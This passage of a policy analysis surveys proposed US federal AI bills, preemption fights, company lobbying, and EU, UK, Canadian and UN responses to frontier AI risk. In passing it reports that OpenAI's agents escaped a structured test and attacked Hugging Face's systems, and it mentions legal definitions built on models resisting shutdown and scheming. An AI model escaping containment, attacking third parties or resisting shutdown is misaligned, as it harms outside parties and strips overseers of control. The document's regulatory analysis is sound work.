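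Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, thinks California may matter more than any other government if AI self-improvement is close. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses of its legislature, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. Frontier developers could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and California has some power to regulate companies that only do business there. Wiblin sees a court challenge as the bigger danger. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and a cap on research would be more likely to draw a lawsuit than a rule about publishing documents.

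### Three federal bills

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on November 19. According to notices from Targeted News Service, the full discussion draft followed on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act the next day. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill that is also called the SAFE AI Act for short.

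The older FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published on June 4. They turned the draft's rules on frontier models into a separate bill within seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since rewritten the bill, but Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

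All three bills would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer, except for the terms of FRONTIER's emergency order. Those terms are from the bill as introduced, as described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

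| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | A license for each advanced model | None that bind |
| Power to block | Commerce Secretary may stop the release of an unacceptably dangerous model | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use if a catastrophe is imminent |
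| Stricter state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive, in Trahan's revision |
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced in December | Introduced in July, revised in November |

MONITOR has the strictest rule on release, since a developer must get approval even if nobody has found a problem. SAFE would also have evaluators test a model before the company used it internally, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing its best models. FRONTIER mainly combines disclosure with audits. Its emergency order is for dangers that officials have already recognised, and in July they did not recognise the danger until the intrusion was over.

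The sponsors disagree about whether government employees or private organisations should do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think-tank, discusses that choice in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on an OpenAI proposal for federal rules. It argues that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories, because private assessors would have to build an industry from scratch. It also warns that an understaffed federal testing agency would either hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones after a brief look.

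SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and his co-authors call ambitious. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek damages even though nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. Trahan's separate bill, the CLAIM Act, would address AI hacking, and Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have written a similar bill.

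### SAFE's limit on capability growth

SAFE is the only one of the three with a rule on the pace of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The wording suggests that each company would set its own limit, and a company racing its competitors would prefer a loose one. The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI could reject a company's limit and impose a lower one.

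Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the first bill to tackle pacing and recursive self-improvement directly. It is the first to propose adjustable limits on pace, but in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. The same newsletter reports that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but that most of its other measures would start only 18 months later. Even if Trump signed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, after the period of March to September 2027 covered by Amodei's forecast of a swarm able to take over the internet.

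A regulator needs time to hire testers and write standards. Congress could avoid some of this delay by putting a simple rule in the statute itself. One example is Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. This rule needs no elaborate standards and could apply as soon as companies and officials agreed on which models it covers.

A fixed rule would also depend less on who is president. SAFE would let CAISI set limits and the Commerce Secretary block models, but both work for the president. An administration that considers catastrophic AI risk a hoax could leave those powers unused. One with a grudge against a company could use them too readily, as Anthropic might fear after the government shut off its two best models in June. A rule that applies automatically to every developer reduces both dangers, but it cannot adapt to a risk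 nobody foresaw.

### Bans and shutdown powers

The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence by abilities that include speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to operate when a person tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring. Current models already speed up AI research, and in July OpenAI's agents got into secured systems. Whether the bill would ban existing models depends on whether a model must meet all the criteria or only some. Casar renewed his call for a ban after Amodei's second essay, writing that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

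Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a narrower proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, far more than any of the state fines.

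Yet the bill would probably not have applied to the July attack. It covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during red-teaming or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, and their main model had no customers. Any rule that starts at release has the same weakness. In 2025 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before marketing them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would have looked for loss of control and "scheming behavior", but only in models that developers planned to market.

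### How preemption works

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also write a preemption clause that overrides state laws even when a company could comply with both state and federal law. The clause may bar states from demanding more than the federal rule does (a ceiling) or only from demanding less (a floor).

For example, California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, it would replace both if it were a ceiling on state requirements, but only California's if it were a floor, because New York's is stricter.

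FRONTIER has changed from blocking state rules of any strength to preempting only weaker ones. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but let states regulate deployed models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could remove all three state frontier laws. The July bill barred new state obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of those laws. Under the version Trahan summarized on November 19, only weaker state rules would be preempted.

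Supporters of a single national rule worry that state laws impose conflicting duties. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, gave the example of state laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his argument that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most.

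Both points matter for AI law in general, but they are weak objections to the frontier laws, which impose their heaviest duties on a few very large companies. A developer can meet the main duties in all three states by publishing one thorough framework, hiring the auditor that Illinois requires, and reporting every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The argument would become much stronger if states required developers to get approval for their models instead of just disclosing information. A model might then pass California's tests but fail New York's, so the strictest state would decide for the whole country.

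Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, wants Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption of state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed freeze on state laws. He was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against it in June. Their objection is strongest if Congress removes state laws first and writes its own standards later, because AI companies would have no binding rules in between.

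### The White House and preemption since 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration wanted to stop states from regulating AI without putting much in place of their laws. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains that Senate Republicans tied a ten-year freeze on state AI laws to federal broadband money to keep it in a budget bill. The Senate still removed the freeze. In December, Trump issued an executive order to pressure states through lawsuits and funding. The order could not cancel a state law, since only Congress or a court can do that.

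The administration also lobbied state legislators, including Republicans. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On February 12, 2026, a White House office told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator of his own party with 69.5 percent of the vote to 30.5.

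Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials' attitudes changed markedly in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said it was unusually good at hacking. Before then, he writes, the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws. The change led to the voluntary reviews and the Accord, but not to support for binding limits. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was still sceptical of strict requirements on companies in June.

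By September, some senators were trying to combine what each side wanted. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. This trade would help safety only if the federal powers are stronger than the state rules they replace and the president is willing to use them.

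### OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions

In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws. In June 2026, it proposed that Congress copy the main rules of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. Large companies would lose little, since they must follow those rules anyway, and preemption would protect them from stricter state rules.

Anthropic's position has shifted more. It opposed the ten-year freeze, and in June 2026 it wrote that without a strong federal law, "states should retain full authority to legislate". In October Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including California's. Under the draft, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would assess developers periodically and report an imminent risk to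 the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal department or agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the last clause might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, accused Anthropic of using the last months of a Republican Congress to trade important state laws for transparency with little enforcement. He also quoted a partial defence from Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock thought the draft was weaker than FRONTIER on emergency powers and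 on the regulator's authority to write rules, but he saw a case for weaker powers for anyone who did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. The draft also gave auditors better access to information than FRONTIER did.

Distrust of the president is a good reason to require a judge's approval, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would preempt California, where the president has no control over enforcement. The October draft is therefore stronger evidence of regulatory capture than most of Anthropic's public record. Six weeks later, after Democrats had won Congress, Amodei used his second essay to call for a federal law that let states go further in most areas. He may have changed his mind, or the company may have realized that the new majority would not pass its first proposal.

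### The November election and the polls

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The party also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Hakeem Jeffries is due to replace Mike Johnson as Speaker in January. The new House members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

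AI was an important issue in the election, but the polls show less clearly what voters want done about it. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily in their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called them a "crucial or major factor". A voter worried only about electricity bills could give that answer. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers.

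Other surveys come closer to the dispute:

- In September, 64 percent of Americans told AP-NORC that AI had been developing "too fast", as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported.
- Earlier in the year, 65 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans.
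- About three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing of advanced AI, even before the summer's incidents, according to Wiblin.

These answers show support for regulation in general, and the Californian figure shows support for testing. Respondents did not have to accept any drawbacks in their answers, and someone who thinks AI has developed too fast may still oppose a slowdown that would delay new medicines or help China. The partisan figures are more useful for predicting what Congress will do, because even among Republicans, a slight majority thought the government had done too little.

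### What a Democratic Congress can do under Trump

From January, Democrats can pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Budget bills can pass with a simple majority, but they may contain only provisions with a real effect on spending or revenue. For this reason, Republicans tied their 2025 freeze to broadband money, and Democrats would have the same difficulty with safety standards.

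Congress can override a Trump veto with two-thirds of those voting in each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. Wiblin thinks there are not quite enough votes yet. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and FRONTIER may lose its most important one. But more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Republicans have helped write the bills on kill switches and on liability for AI hacking.

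Congress could also put AI rules in the defence bill, which it has to pass every year. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode only one veto, on the defence bill for 2021, because members of both parties were unwilling to go without a defence bill over parts the president disliked. Members of both parties are now trying to put limits on chip exports to China into the next one, with support from Johnson and Jeffries. An audit requirement for models that the armed forces use would fit more naturally into a defence bill than a general limit on the speed of AI research, and a group of determined senators could refuse to vote for the bill unless the speed limit was removed.

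Committees can call executives to testify and subpoena company records without Trump's signature. Hearings can reveal that a company is racing, but committees cannot use them to force it to slow down. The incoming chairs plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee could ask Anthropic for the evidence it removed from METR's report, or ask OpenAI how the July agents acquired their behaviour in training. If administration officials refused to cooperate, however, Congress would normally have to rely on Trump's Justice Department to prosecute them, or bring a slow civil case.

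Congress also sets CAISI's budget. With more staff, CAISI could test more models under the existing voluntary arrangements, although Trump would have to sign the spending bill. Because preemption takes an act of Congress, the new majority can protect state laws by not passing one. AP reports that lawmakers have not yet agreed on whether federal restrictions should override state ones. Until they do, any binding limit on the pace of development is more likely to come from California than from the federal government.

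## Governments outside the United States and China

European Union law already requires frontier developers to address the risk of losing control of their models, while Congress has passed no such law. A government can deny that risk, accept it only in words, or also impose legal duties and have people able to test the models. Trump denied the risk in September 2026, though his officials were testing models at the time. Leaders in Europe, Britain and Canada have mostly accepted it, but they differ greatly in what they can do about it.

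| | What leaders have said | Who tests models | Duties on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump calls the danger a hoax | CAISI, with about $10 million a year | No federal statute on loss of control |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen wants to pace frontier models | A unit of 36 people in Brussels | The AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Andy Burnham fears that AI could outrun human control | The AI Security Institute, with about $80 million a year | Voluntary cooperation |
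| Canada | Mark Carney wants joint regulation with the United States and China | Joint work with the British institute | Voluntary commitments |

### Loss of control in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with *systemic risk*. This is, roughly, a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

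A code of practice from July 2025 sets out steps for meeting these duties. It names four risks that every signer must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control in much the usual way and lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and models that improve AI without human help.

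A company that follows the code first decides what level of each risk it would find unacceptable. It tests the model against those levels, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff, and adds safeguards where needed. Before putting the model on the market, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Signers promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

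That promise resembles the capability thresholds Dario Amodei proposed in November. But each company sets its own thresholds, and the code does not limit how fast a company with adequate safeguards may develop AI. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, wrote that much of what he wanted had become law in Europe in August 2025. That is fair for risk assessment and partly fair for outside evaluation. But the Act does not give evaluators employee-like access or limit the speed of AI development.

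Companies must obey the Act, but they can choose whether to sign the code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

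The Act has the same gap as many of the American bills. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

### What Brussels can enforce

Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

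The AI Office first used these powers on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent legally binding questions to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already in use. It also wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

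The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so the delay does not suspend the duties on loss of control. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, but few of those models are still at the frontier.

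A shortage of inspectors may matter more than the delays. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which wants the new powers used early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She advised the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, which would also make the best use of its small staff.

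### Three answers to Amodei and a summit in Dublin

Responding to Amodei's essay on September 14, the European Commission's technology spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was up to companies to prove that their services were safe. Asked whether the Commission wanted faster or slower frontier development, he said it favoured innovation that complied with the AI Act, according to the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

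The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called an agreement to slow down unrealistic because "there will always be someone" who wants to speed up. Levante-EMV's *Europa ve "poco realista" la propuesta de Anthropic de un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that she preferred an international agreement on safety rules. She considered cybersecurity the main present risk, expected biological risks to follow, and did not share the fear that AI threatens humanity's existence. Of the senior Europeans who answered Amodei, she came closest to dismissing that danger, but she also called the agents' attacks on companies unacceptable and compared AI to nuclear technology.

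On September 16 her superior, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, sided with Amodei. In her annual address she called for pacing frontier models, Euronews reported in *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). She also promised to convene the laboratories to discuss how public authorities could help them do it, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026). Virkkunen's objection applies less to this plan than to a worldwide deal, since authorities can help willing companies even if others refuse. But von der Leyen did not propose a binding limit.

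Two months later, EU leaders talked more about falling behind. At their first strategic discussion of AI, in Dublin on November 13, von der Leyen urged Europe to "accelerate" its use of AI. She spoke of seven large computing centers costing about €30 billion and of at least €500 billion for technological independence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, joined the leaders for the discussion of competitiveness.

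The leaders also held a session on safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned about advanced AI since he left Google in 2023, spoke to them, and von der Leyen had said beforehand that they would discuss AI escaping control, as Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* reported. Estonia and Finland asked for a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). The leaders made no major decisions and plan to return to AI on February 5, 2027.

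Wider use of AI is compatible with slower frontier development, because a hospital can adopt today's models while developers delay the next ones. Public money for European frontier models is harder to reconcile with von der Leyen's call, because another serious competitor would make the race harder to slow. Europeans who want such models can answer that Europe will have little say in how the race is run if it has no frontier models of its own.

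### Britain's testers and its missing law

Britain is in almost the opposite position to the EU. It has a strong testing body but, as far as the public record shows, no law that requires developers to cooperate with it. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studies whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, whether they could escape human control, and how well their safeguards hold. It can test a public model as any customer could, but it cannot stop a release. It needs the developer's help to test a model before release or with its safeguards off, as in its hacking tests of OpenAI's Astra models.

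The British government rejected a stronger power the day before Amodei's essay was published. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let ministers order an emergency shutdown. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports the government's reply that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere. This is true, but an emergency power could still help if runaway agents were operating in a British data center.

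After the call for a slowdown, a UK parliamentary committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on September 22 (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, neither accepted nor rejected slower development in two statements that followed. On September 23 he wrote to a committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). A week later he said there was too much "doomerism" in Westminster and that he wanted a middle course between that and "boomerism" (Politics Home, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

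Prime Minister Andy Burnham sounded much more worried on November 30. He told a committee of lawmakers that AI was at a "tipping point" and that recursive self-improvement had come a lot closer in recent months. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he cited the institute's view that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though the institute is not certain of this. Its view is close to Amodei's premise, but the institute is a government body and has no shares to sell.

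Burnham proposes human control of AI, openness from developers, independent oversight, and keeping the technology from people who would misuse it. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. He has also set up a ministerial committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the institute to develop international standards with industry, according to El Balad. He did not propose a limit on the pace of development, and a compact would not by itself give the institute inspection powers.

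### The Paris Call and the appeals at the United Nations

France and Canada called for common rules, but neither Emmanuel Macron nor Mark Carney appears to have said whether development should slow down. They met on September 20 in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a French territory off the Canadian coast, where Carney urged the United States and China to join them in ensuring "adequate regulation", according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*.

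Canada joined 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, in a statement at the UN General Assembly. They proposed exploring an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The proposal links government action to capability, although a meeting would not stop a developer from crossing a threshold. On the same day, Trump told the assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

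Macron gathered about 50 participants on November 9, some of them by video, for talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it that day, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Britain, Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, but Britain, Japan and the United States were not among the first signers. China, Google and Meta were not among them either, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted.

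ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the main commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will create a common way of evaluating models, including for loss of control, and publish results that are not sensitive in a shared repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents.
- Developers will disclose known risks, admit qualified independent experts and build ways to interrupt their models.
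- Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage.

The Paris Call's text goes further than the White House Accord's on publishing results and sharing warnings across borders. But it sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and, as Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out, it gives no authority the power to order a halt. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the Call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

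Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists practical steps he wanted, such as comparable assessments, shared lessons from incidents and more capacity for countries to test AI themselves. He said the aim was not to stop innovation. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

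Even if they are on schedule, the UN framework and Burnham's compact would both arrive in November 2027, after the period covered by Amodei's botnet forecast.

### How far foreign governments can slow American developers

Most of the leading developers are American, an objection some members of the European Parliament raised as soon as von der Leyen had spoken, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). A European regulator can keep a model off the European market, but it has much less influence over a model that an American company trains in the United States and uses only internally. These internal models are the most likely to speed up AI research.

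AI companies need revenue to pay for training, so access to customers still matters a great deal to them. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call by late November. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports his proposal that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a market. Such a condition could also affect how models are developed if buyers' governments required proof that independent evaluators had observed the training. Google and Meta would then have to comply or lose those customers, whether or not they had signed any agreement.

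A government that refuses a model also gives up its benefits. The EU's cybersecurity agency had just begun using Anthropic's Mythos to find flaws in European systems when Virkkunen spoke. In June, the United States had shown how easily it could cut Europeans off when it ordered Anthropic to block foreign users. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the order led the G7 countries to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models. Countries asking Washington for access are in a weak position to threaten American companies.

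They may also fear retaliation. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". A large fine under the AI Act would probably bring a similar response, even if the company had plainly broken the rules.

Britain and the Netherlands have more direct means of slowing AI development. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate the frontier research done in Britain, though Google could move the work. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands already restricts exports of these machines to China, and wider restrictions would eventually slow the growth of computing power everywhere. Wider restrictions would have little effect within a year or two, because chipmakers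 already own many of the machines, and would bring the Netherlands into conflict with the United States, its most important ally.
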